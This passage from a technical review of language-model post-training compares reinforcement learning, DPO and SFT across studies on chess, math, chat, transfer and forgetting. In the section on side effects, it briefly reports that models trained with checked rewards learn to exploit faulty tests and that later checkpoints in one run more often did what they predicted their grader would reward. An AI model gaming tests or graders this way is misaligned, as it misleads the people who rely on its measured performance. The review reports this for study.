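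This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. Those solutions may have introduced methods that the student then learned to use reliably, which would fit the earlier finding that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve.

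Some starting scores also look too low. An 8B model distilled from a newer version of R1 scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, even though Wen and colleagues had considered the same model good enough to judge solutions to competition problems. The prompt or a length limit may have kept it from giving a complete answer. If so, some of the gain could come from the model adapting to the test conditions.

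### Chess models trained from scratch

It is hard to tell what an ordinary language model already learned in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by training small models on chess. The models had the same kind of architecture as a language model, but a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each move took four tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They removed any game containing a position from the puzzles used later for training or testing.

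The next stage was SFT on reasoning written as a sequence of chess moves, with no English. A pretrained 200M model generated possible continuations from each position, and the models learned to list several of them before choosing the best one. Finally, the team used GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

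The reinforcement learning experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model, quickly at first and then more slowly, but stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. For those models, spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise pass@16 further.

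The team then asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning from an earlier pretraining checkpoint leaves more compute for it, but the starting model is weaker. The share for reinforcement learning that gave the highest pass@1 rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20M model. A formula fitted to all the runs gave a similar trend across model sizes, with a best share of about 20% at the budget at which a 50M model becomes the best choice and about 28% at the budget at which a 680M model does.

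That formula also describes how pretraining affects later gains:

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

L is the model's loss on human games after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the expected score at C_ref, which is higher when the loss is lower. The function g gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds, and it grows mainly with T. Better pretraining therefore gave the models a higher score and helped them improve faster. The formula applies only before the scores level off.

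In chess, the researchers could also estimate the probability of every legal move before and after training. They did this for a 50M model, averaging over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This mixture of effects helps explain how pass@1 could rise while pass@16 hardly changed.

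In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move was the most likely, though another wrong move still had substantial probability.

Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. If it had sharpened them equally everywhere, the logarithms of the move probabilities before and after training would form a straight line when plotted against each other. By step 750, a straight line explained only 56% of the variation.

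But "nearly absent" overstates how rare these moves were. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. The change is much bigger than uniform sharpening would produce, but the model could already find many of these moves with far fewer samples than it would need to find a solution that appears once in a million attempts.

Training also led the models to consider more alternatives and propose better moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still rarely found long winning lines. This might be because the example reasoning used in SFT came from a small model and was not especially deep.

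To see whether the scaling pattern extends beyond chess, the team pretrained a 1B language model, mostly on mathematical text, and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints. Again, longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement. But the exact shares of compute probably don't carry over to large language models, because chess puzzles have one correct solution, can be checked exactly, and require no knowledge of the world.

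### Combining skills

A model may have every skill a solution requires and still be unable to combine them. Shen and colleagues cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which shows that reinforcement learning can compose skills from pretraining into new ones. A model that can carry out two operations separately learns to apply one to the result of the other.

The distinction between new and existing abilities is less clear when a model learns to combine skills it already has. A model that can add and multiply may still be unable to plan a calculation that needs both. If the starting model's answers almost never showed a particular combination, it is reasonable to call that combination a new skill.

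Greater reliability can also look like a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about 1% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. This matters especially for agents, which may have to get hundreds of actions right in a row.

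Shen and colleagues describe another 2025 study, by Sun and colleagues, in which models suddenly learned to solve some problems after a period without progress and failed completely on others. Success on a long task can rise quickly while the individual steps improve gradually, so a sudden jump doesn't prove that the models lacked the ability before.

### Changes inside the model

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for the difference inside the network by studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. They estimated which heads mattered for a given task before and after training, and called a head "emergent" if it became important only after training.

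The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same math dataset with either SFT or GRPO and repeated the analysis every 100 steps. SFT produced many emergent heads. About half appeared in the first 100 steps, and most were still active at the end. GRPO produced fewer, which came and went as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained at the end. This supports the view that reinforcement learning changes a model selectively, while SFT adds more lasting components.

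Park and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's parameters. If the model already has most of what it needs, a small change could make it use the right method more often. But the number of changed parameters doesn't measure how new the resulting ability is, because even a small change can connect two existing skills, and a large one can alter little more than style.

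Individual heads also had mixed effects. When the team halved the strength of certain heads that had appeared during GRPO, the untrained model's score fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024 but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH. The AIME drop is from four correct answers to one, so it could easily be noise. The contrast between SFT and GRPO is more informative because it appeared across many checkpoints.

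### Elicitation, and what counts as new

Most of this evidence fits Lambert's general account of post-training as elicitation, which means drawing out and strengthening useful behavior that the base model already has. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and spends the year improving the rest of the car. The chassis limits what the team can achieve, but a season's improvements can still be very large. Unlike the superficial alignment hypothesis, this view doesn't imply that a thousand good examples are enough, or that later training changes only the form of the answers.

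Elicitation explains why better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive and why starting models do so well when given many attempts. It fits less easily with the puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead after thousands of attempts, or with skills that appear only in combination. If these cases counted as elicitation because the base model had the potential to learn them, so would almost any ability that a model can learn, and the claim would no longer be testable.

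Whether an ability looks new can depend on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10. The starting model would have only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so the ability would usually look new. With 100,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed, and training would appear to have made an existing ability more reliable. The reweighting formula can produce the whole change with 1/β at about 11.4, so even an improvement this large is compatible with elicitation.

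The change is a large gain for users whether it is called a new ability or greater reliability. The starting model needs 10,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer, while the trained model usually succeeds on the first.

The distinction matters more to developers because it affects what they should do next. Reinforcement learning can probably make a model reliable at a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts. If the model never solves the problem in a practical number of attempts, developers are more likely to make progress with easier problems that build toward it, solutions from a stronger model or better pretraining than with more attempts.

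## Does the source of the reward matter more than the training algorithm?

In published comparisons, changing what gets rewarded has usually made more difference than changing the formula that turns rewards into updates. It also matters whether a model trains on its own new answers or on a fixed set collected earlier. No experiment has varied all three factors on one model at equal compute. The best evidence comes from open training recipes that apply preference fine-tuning and outcome-reward reinforcement learning to the same model in turn, and from smaller experiments that combine one method's reward with the other's algorithm.

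### Stage-by-stage results in two open recipes

Tülu 3 (November 2024) showed early on that preference training can raise math scores a lot. Its 8B model scored 31.5% on MATH after SFT, 42.0% after DPO on pairs mostly judged by GPT-4o, and 43.7% after reinforcement learning with verifiers. After the same three stages, it scored 76.2%, 84.3% and 87.6% on GSM8K, and 12.4%, 33.5% and 34.5% on AlpacaEval. DPO therefore added more than reinforcement learning did on all three tests, including the two in math.

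The Allen Institute for AI published its next recipe, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a year later. It covers two kinds of model, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. All went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The table shows the 32B models' scores after SFT and the points that each later stage added. OMEGA is a set of math problems, IFBench tests whether models can follow unfamiliar constraints on an answer, and PopQA tests factual knowledge.

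| Test | Think, after SFT | Added by DPO | Added by RL | Instruct, after SFT | Added by DPO | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 | 8.2 | +15.1 | +34.6 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | +2.1 | +8.2 | 15.5 | +17.8 | +8.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.4 | 35.4 | +14.2 | +5.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | −2.6 | +33.7 | 29.7 | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 | 79.0 | +2.9 | −1.0 |
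| PopQA | 33.1 | +3.9 | −6.1 | 23.7 | +4.8 | −3.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | +9.5 | −9.5 | 42.2 | +27.5 | −9.9 |

The DPO and reinforcement learning stages both improved math. Reinforcement learning added more on AIME, while DPO added more on programming, factual questions and chat. Reinforcement learning also lowered both models' AlpacaEval win rates, and in the Think model it cancelled DPO's entire gain on that benchmark.

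The smaller Think model gained less from reinforcement learning. At 7B, DPO added 5.1 points on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, and reinforcement learning added 1.9 and 0.1.

SFT probably contributed the most, although the gain is hard to measure because the team tested the base models with different prompts. The 32B Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8% on MATH, and the Think model scored 95.6% after SFT. That gap is too large for the prompts to explain most of it. The SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, many of them long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. R1 had learned to write such solutions partly through outcome rewards, so some of what Olmo 3 gained from SFT came indirectly from those rewards.

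The other two stages also don't match the usual labels. For the Think models' DPO stage, the team preferred answers from a large model to answers from a small one, without having a person or AI judge compare them. About a fifth of the prompts in the Think models' reinforcement learning data were general chat requests, and an AI judge scored the answers to those. The table therefore compares two training stages, neither of which used a single kind of reward.

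### What the order of stages hides

An early training stage can produce the easy gains, leaving less for the next stage to improve. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to the 7B Think model both with and without DPO first. IFEval tests whether a model follows constraints that a program can check.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
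|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Applied directly after SFT, DPO alone added 5.1 points on AIME 2025 and reinforcement learning alone added 4.8, but together they added only 6.6. In the usual order, reinforcement learning comes after DPO and would be credited with only 1.5 points, which understates its effect. The model seems to have learned some of the same things about math from both stages. The stages overlapped less on IFEval, where DPO lowered the score and reinforcement learning raised it.

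These are single runs of 1,000 steps, so differences of about a point could be noise. The average is still higher with both stages. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model at every number of attempts up to 32, so DPO did more than make existing successes more frequent. The DPO model therefore gave reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reinforce.

The stages also used very different amounts of compute. A set of DPO runs on the 32B Think model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. After the model's first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a hundred times as much.

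The result depended heavily on this extra training. After the first 750 steps, reinforcement learning had added 1.8 points on AIME 2025 and 13.2 on IFBench. By step 2,300, those gains had grown to 7.4 and 33.7 points, and the team stopped because it ran out of compute, before performance had leveled off. Reinforcement learning had therefore added less than DPO to the AIME score at the first release, but more a few weeks later.

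More DPO training would not necessarily have kept up. In tests on preference data for the Instruct model, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, though AIME 2024 scores kept rising for longer. DPO's GPU-hours above are also low partly because they leave out the training of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which generated the good answers in its preference pairs.

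### The same pairs in a smaller model

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (November 2026) reused part of Olmo 3's preference data and got a different result. They trained a one-billion-parameter model almost entirely on mathematics. They distilled a 3B reasoning model into it, trained it with DPO on Olmo 3's math pairs, and then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT. The average score across their seven math tests changed as follows.

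| Stage | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 56.3 | |
| DPO | 56.0 | −0.3 |
| First RL run | 64.4 | +8.4 |
| Second RL run | 64.2 | −0.2 |
| SFT, with a higher length limit | 70.0 | +5.8 |
| Third RL run | 72.8 | +2.7 |

DPO raised the scores on three of the tests and lowered them on the other four, while the first reinforcement learning run raised all seven. But answer length complicates the comparison. On problems from recent research papers, DPO increased the average answer from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000 when the token limit was generous. The DPO scores come from tests that cut answers off at 61,440 tokens, so many attempts probably never reached a final answer. Reinforcement learning then shortened the average to 34,000 tokens.

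Some of the 8.4 points may therefore come from finishing on time. But the model scored 8.0 points higher after this run than before DPO, so reinforcement learning did more than undo the harm from DPO.

The three reinforcement learning runs all rewarded correct final answers, yet they added 8.4, 0 and 2.7 points. By the end of the second run, the reward had stopped rising. Prignano and colleagues then used SFT to train the model in areas of mathematics where it was weak, after which reinforcement learning helped again. The third run also allowed longer answers and used a value model to estimate progress within each answer, so the new starting point may not explain all of the gain. Still, the results show that judging a method by one stage of one recipe can be misleading.

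### Preference algorithms with checked answers

DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which a developer can create with an answer key by sampling several solutions to each problem and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. In 2024, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which used DPO with checked answers and no reinforcement learning algorithm.

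They started with Llama 2 70B Chat and repeated two steps.

1. The current model wrote many solutions to each training problem, and the team sorted them by whether the final answer was correct.
2. The team trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They used the DPO loss plus a second term that directly raised the probability of the correct solution, as SFT does.

Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Training on checked results can therefore produce large gains without PPO or GRPO.

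The four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points on GSM8K. The gains shrank quickly even though the reward was a comparison with an answer key, which leaves little for the model to exploit. Every round reused the same training problems, and fewer of them yielded useful preference pairs as the model improved. Khatri and colleagues found a similar leveling off in reinforcement learning with a fixed set of problems.

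With the second term in the loss, the first round reached 73.1% on GSM8K, whereas ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs reached 61.8%. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less probable. For a chat answer, this may do little harm because many other good answers remain. On a math problem, some of the lost probability can go to wrong solutions. The extra term prevents this by keeping the probability of the correct solution high. The loss function can therefore matter a lot when it fixes a specific problem.

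### Pairs that show only a difference in quality

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) argues that neither answer in a preference pair has to be good, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

SFT moves a model toward the answers in its training data, so it can make the model worse if the model already writes better ones. DPO moves a model in the direction of the difference between two answers. Suppose both solutions to a problem are clumsy, but only the preferred one checks its result. SFT on the preferred solution would teach the clumsiness along with the checking, while DPO would mainly teach the checking because both solutions are clumsy.

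To test this at scale, the team trained 8B models to prefer answers from a 3B model to answers from a 1.5B model. Across 11 benchmarks, the result matched Tülu 3, which started from the same base model but used GPT-4o for supervision. Neither small model's answers would have been good enough for the 8B models to imitate.

Olmo 3's DPO stage applies this idea with a much larger difference, taking the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with SFT on the preferred answers alone, starting from a development version of the 7B Think model.

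| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.3 | 58.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 |
| DPO, preferring those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 | 66.3 |

The same preferred answers made the model worse when used for SFT and better when used for DPO. DPO also learned from the rejected answers, so the data differed as well as the algorithm, which weakens the evidence that the algorithm matters. The drop after SFT is odd because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, scored 83.2 on the same ten tests, far above the model that was imitating it. The team suspects that its earlier SFT data was better than these answers.

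The preference labels also carry information about correctness. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scored 71.0% on AIME 2025, and the rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B, which scored 15.2%. On math problems, the preferred answer must therefore often have been right when the rejected one was wrong. Preferring the larger model's answer is a noisy substitute for checking against an answer key, which may help explain why this preference stage improved math so much.

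The team also compared sources of preference data for a development version of the 7B Instruct model. All the runs used DPO, so the differences in results come from the preference pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Average of nine tests | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| AI judge, answers from strong models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| AI judge, with the worst answer rejected and weak models included | 57.4 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
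| Large model preferred to small model | 57.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| The previous two sources combined | 60.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

Changing the preference pairs raised the average gain from 3.5 points to 8.5. The first AI-judged set used a newer judge and better answers than the team's previous preference data, yet did no better. The team thinks most of the answers were so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. Including bad answers partly fixed this.

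All three sources of preference pairs gave similar win rates on AlpacaEval, but preferring the large model's answers raised MATH scores about twice as much as either kind of AI-judged pair did.

### Written reasoning with a preference reward

Reasoning models usually learn to write long chains of thought by training on checked answers, while standard RLHF trains a model to reply immediately. When reasoning models do better, either the reward from checked answers or the reasoning itself could be responsible. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen separated the two by keeping the preference reward and training models to reason before replying.

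Their models wrote out long reasoning before replying to everyday requests, such as planning meals or outlining an essay. A reward model trained on preferences scored the result. The team did 40 training runs on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using DPO, PPO and GRPO.

Models that reasoned before answering consistently did better than those trained with standard RLHF, scoring 3 to 7 points higher on three chat benchmarks and 1 to 3 points higher on tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge. The approach also worked without SFT. A Llama 3.1 8B base model trained this way on only about 7,000 prompts outperformed Meta's instruction-tuned version, whose post-training used more than 25 million examples.

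Long reasoning can therefore be useful without a verifier. The reward came from preferences in both conditions, so the source of the reward can't explain the gain. But the main improvement was on chat benchmarks scored by AI judges, which can favor style over accuracy. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a preference reward can teach difficult math or programming. Microsoft's third specialist doesn't settle the question either. It was trained with the same version of GRPO as the math specialist but mostly on preference rewards, and its prompts were different too.

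### Why new answers help

Ordinary DPO is offline because it trains on pairs collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO are online because the model writes new answers during training. Online training usually gives better results, even when its reward model was trained on the same pairs that DPO used.

Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model often outperforms fine-tuning directly on the same preference data. This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and answers sampled from the policy don't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches end at the same policy if optimization is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

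They then tested for the difference by training small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO for both the offline and online versions to rule out the effect of the algorithm. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps.

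With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the team used less of the preference data. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without further human labels.

The team attributes this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer can be easier to learn than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, for example, a model only needs to know that the route must reach the exit without going through a wall, but to find one, a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction, which takes many more examples. Similarly, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn what makes a summary good but too few to learn how to write a good one for every post.

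On this account, the reward model first learns a fairly simple rule from the data. Online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule, which excludes many other policies that would fit the original pairs equally well. Offline DPO has to search directly among all the policies that fit the pairs.

Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at choosing its best summaries as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than the rewards implied by a DPO-trained model, although both had learned from the same data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the rival idea that online training helps only because it provides extra examples.

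The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases.

- **Two-word summaries:** Writing such a short summary takes almost no planning, so it should be about as easy to learn as judging one. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
- **Word overlap:** The team rewarded summaries for using the same words in the same order as a person's reference summary. To judge these, a reward model would need to know the reference, and a policy that knew the reference could just copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

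These tests make the explanation more convincing because the advantage disappeared where predicted. But they used one task and small models, and the team describes the explanation only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

The argument applies to outcome rewards too. An answer key removes the need to learn how to judge the final answer, but solving the problem can still be extremely hard. Some of the success of reinforcement learning on math may therefore come from combining an easy check with new attempts. A developer who used the same answer key only to label a fixed set of old solutions would miss part of that benefit. The team expects online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as agent work, but did not test this.

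### Algorithms under identical conditions

Most papers on new algorithms use their own models, data and code, so their results are hard to compare. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a shared framework called OXRL and used it for about 240 training runs. The main comparison used eight methods to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K training problems. SFT imitated the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs built from the models' own answers. The table shows GSM8K test accuracy for four of the methods. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and corrects for answer length.

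| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run |

Among these methods, online reinforcement learning ranked first and SimPO last at 1.5B parameters, but SimPO ranked first at 7B. SFT barely improved on the starting model at 7B. A developer who relied on tests of the small model to choose an algorithm for the large one would have chosen poorly.

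Much of this reversal comes from formatting, because the scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, SimPO's 7B score would fall by 4.9 points to about 81% and SFT's would rise by 3.9 points to about 80%, nearly closing their 9-point gap. The table omits the 3B models for a similar reason. Their starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one, so its strict score mostly measures formatting.

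The differences were also confined to the kind of problem used in training. At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems, where SGRPO fell from first place to fourth. On three tests of general reasoning, every method stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model. These were short runs on easy problems, so they don't show what would happen in a run like Olmo 3's, but they suggest that a gain on the training task alone is weak evidence of a gain in general capability.

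A separate set of 100 runs compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B parameters, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than standard DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 9 for training online instead of offline and about 50 for model size.

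The estimate for the loss function is probably too low. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the difference was not significant under the strict threshold, so the test could easily have missed smaller gains. ORPO adds an SFT loss to the preference loss, similar to the extra term that helped Pang and colleagues. The estimate for model size is probably too high because it includes the formatting failures at 3B.

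The study is also limited to one model family up to 7B, and it tested the online methods only on the two smallest sizes. At 1.5B, SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT, so the methods used unequal compute despite the "identical infrastructure". The 7B runs trained only a small set of added parameters, although this made little difference in a check at 3B. A bug initially gave supposedly independent runs the same data order, and the author repeated the main comparisons at 1.5B and 3B after fixing it.

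The tests also used only the model's most likely answer to each question. The ranking could change with more attempts, as it did on Minerva when Wu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning.

### Results by reward and algorithm

The table sorts the main results by reward and algorithm. Each number comes from comparing models within a single study. The studies used different models and tests, so a larger number in one cell doesn't mean that its combination of reward and algorithm is better.

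| Source of the reward | DPO and related methods | PPO or GRPO and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Tülu 3 8B: +10.5 points on MATH and +21.1 on AlpacaEval. Swamy and colleagues: a win rate 10 to 12 points higher with new answers than with fixed pairs. | Bhaskar, Ye and Chen: 3 to 7 points more on chat tests when the model reasons first. |
| Checks on the result | Pang and colleagues: +26.0 points on GSM8K over four rounds. | Prignano and colleagues: +8.4 points across seven math tests in the first run. Li: +26.8 points on GSM8K at 1.5B. |

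Olmo 3 doesn't fit neatly into either row because its DPO pairs reflected which model wrote each answer, and its reinforcement learning used both checks and an AI judge.

The evidence is weakest for preference rewards with PPO or GRPO on math and programming. The results for preference rewards with these algorithms are about chat, and in the larger study by Hou and colleagues, the reward model was trained on correctness labels for math and code. A clean test would train a reward model only on people's choices between solutions, run GRPO against it for thousands of steps, and measure accuracy with an answer key.

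The evidence for DPO with checked answers is better, but most of it comes from an older model, fairly easy problems and short training. It is unclear whether renewing the preference pairs and the problems during training would let DPO keep improving for as long as GRPO has in the largest runs. Answering that would require testing all four combinations of algorithm and reward source on one base model, with the same prompts and the same total compute, including the compute used to sample answers and train the reward model.

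## How far do the gains reach beyond checkable tasks, and what side effects come with them?

Reinforcement learning on math problems can also make a model better at programming and science, but the gains in other areas are uneven. It usually damages the model's other skills less than SFT does. To train directly on writing or advice, developers need AI judges, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as reward models. One side effect of checked rewards is that models learn to exploit faulty tests. In one OpenAI training run, later checkpoints were also more likely to do what they predicted their grader would reward.

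### Transfer from math to other tasks

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models on math, on other kinds of reasoning, and on tasks that need little reasoning. Many of the models that did well at math had not improved elsewhere. Training method was a better predictor of whether gains carried over than model size or family. Models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

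Published models differ in many ways, so the team also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with both methods on the same math problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The GRPO version was rewarded for correct answers. Each of the first three rows of the table shows averages over four tests.

| Tests | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
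| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

The team summarized transfer with an index:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on math)

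On the tests that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for SFT. But relative gains give a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores. One conversational question-answering test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, accounts for almost 90% of the +29.3.

Some of the changes probably come from answer format. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgment on whether a text contains made-up information, so random guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it rarely answered in the expected form. Format may also have contributed to the gains, since both methods raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to more than 65. The programming result is more convincing because one method raised the score by 11 points and the other lowered it by 8. On IFEval, reinforcement learning preserved the model's ability but added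 little to it.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, studied a narrower kind of transfer, in which the task stays the same but a rule changes. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and was tested on using "left" and "right" instead. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

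| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from SFT making the model worse. After SFT, the model scored 1.3% on the navigation task, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Reinforcement learning added only 3 to 4 points in the card game.

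The title also makes the two methods sound more separate than they were. The team started reinforcement learning from a model that had already gone through SFT, because the model needed SFT to produce a stable output format. During reinforcement learning, a verifier also gave the model feedback in words and let it revise its answer. Allowing more revisions improved the results under new rules.

Better data can help SFT transfer. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that filtering the training examples can narrow SFT's gap with RL in models that handle images and text.

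These experiments don't show whether gains carry over from training environments to ordinary work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models master everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still disappoint in real use. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice.

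### Forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much existing ability a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. Because training settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

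With GRPO, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. With SFT, even small gains in math came with large losses on those benchmarks, while for science and tool use the losses became severe only as the model approached high accuracy on the new task. Training did not include a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

To find the cause, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize items of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. They then trained it further on the digits alone and checked how well it still recognized clothing. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so there were many ways to get a perfect score. If the network already labels a 4 as "4", reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to change. SFT labels of "0" for every even digit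 are just as correct, but training on them forces a large change.

How much the network forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task. A simple curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. At a given KL divergence, the training method made no difference. SFT on correct labels chosen to minimize KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills about as well as reinforcement learning.

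Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it trains the model on answers it already gives, which keeps the changes to the model small. Developers can get some of the same benefit from SFT by choosing examples close to the model's own answers.

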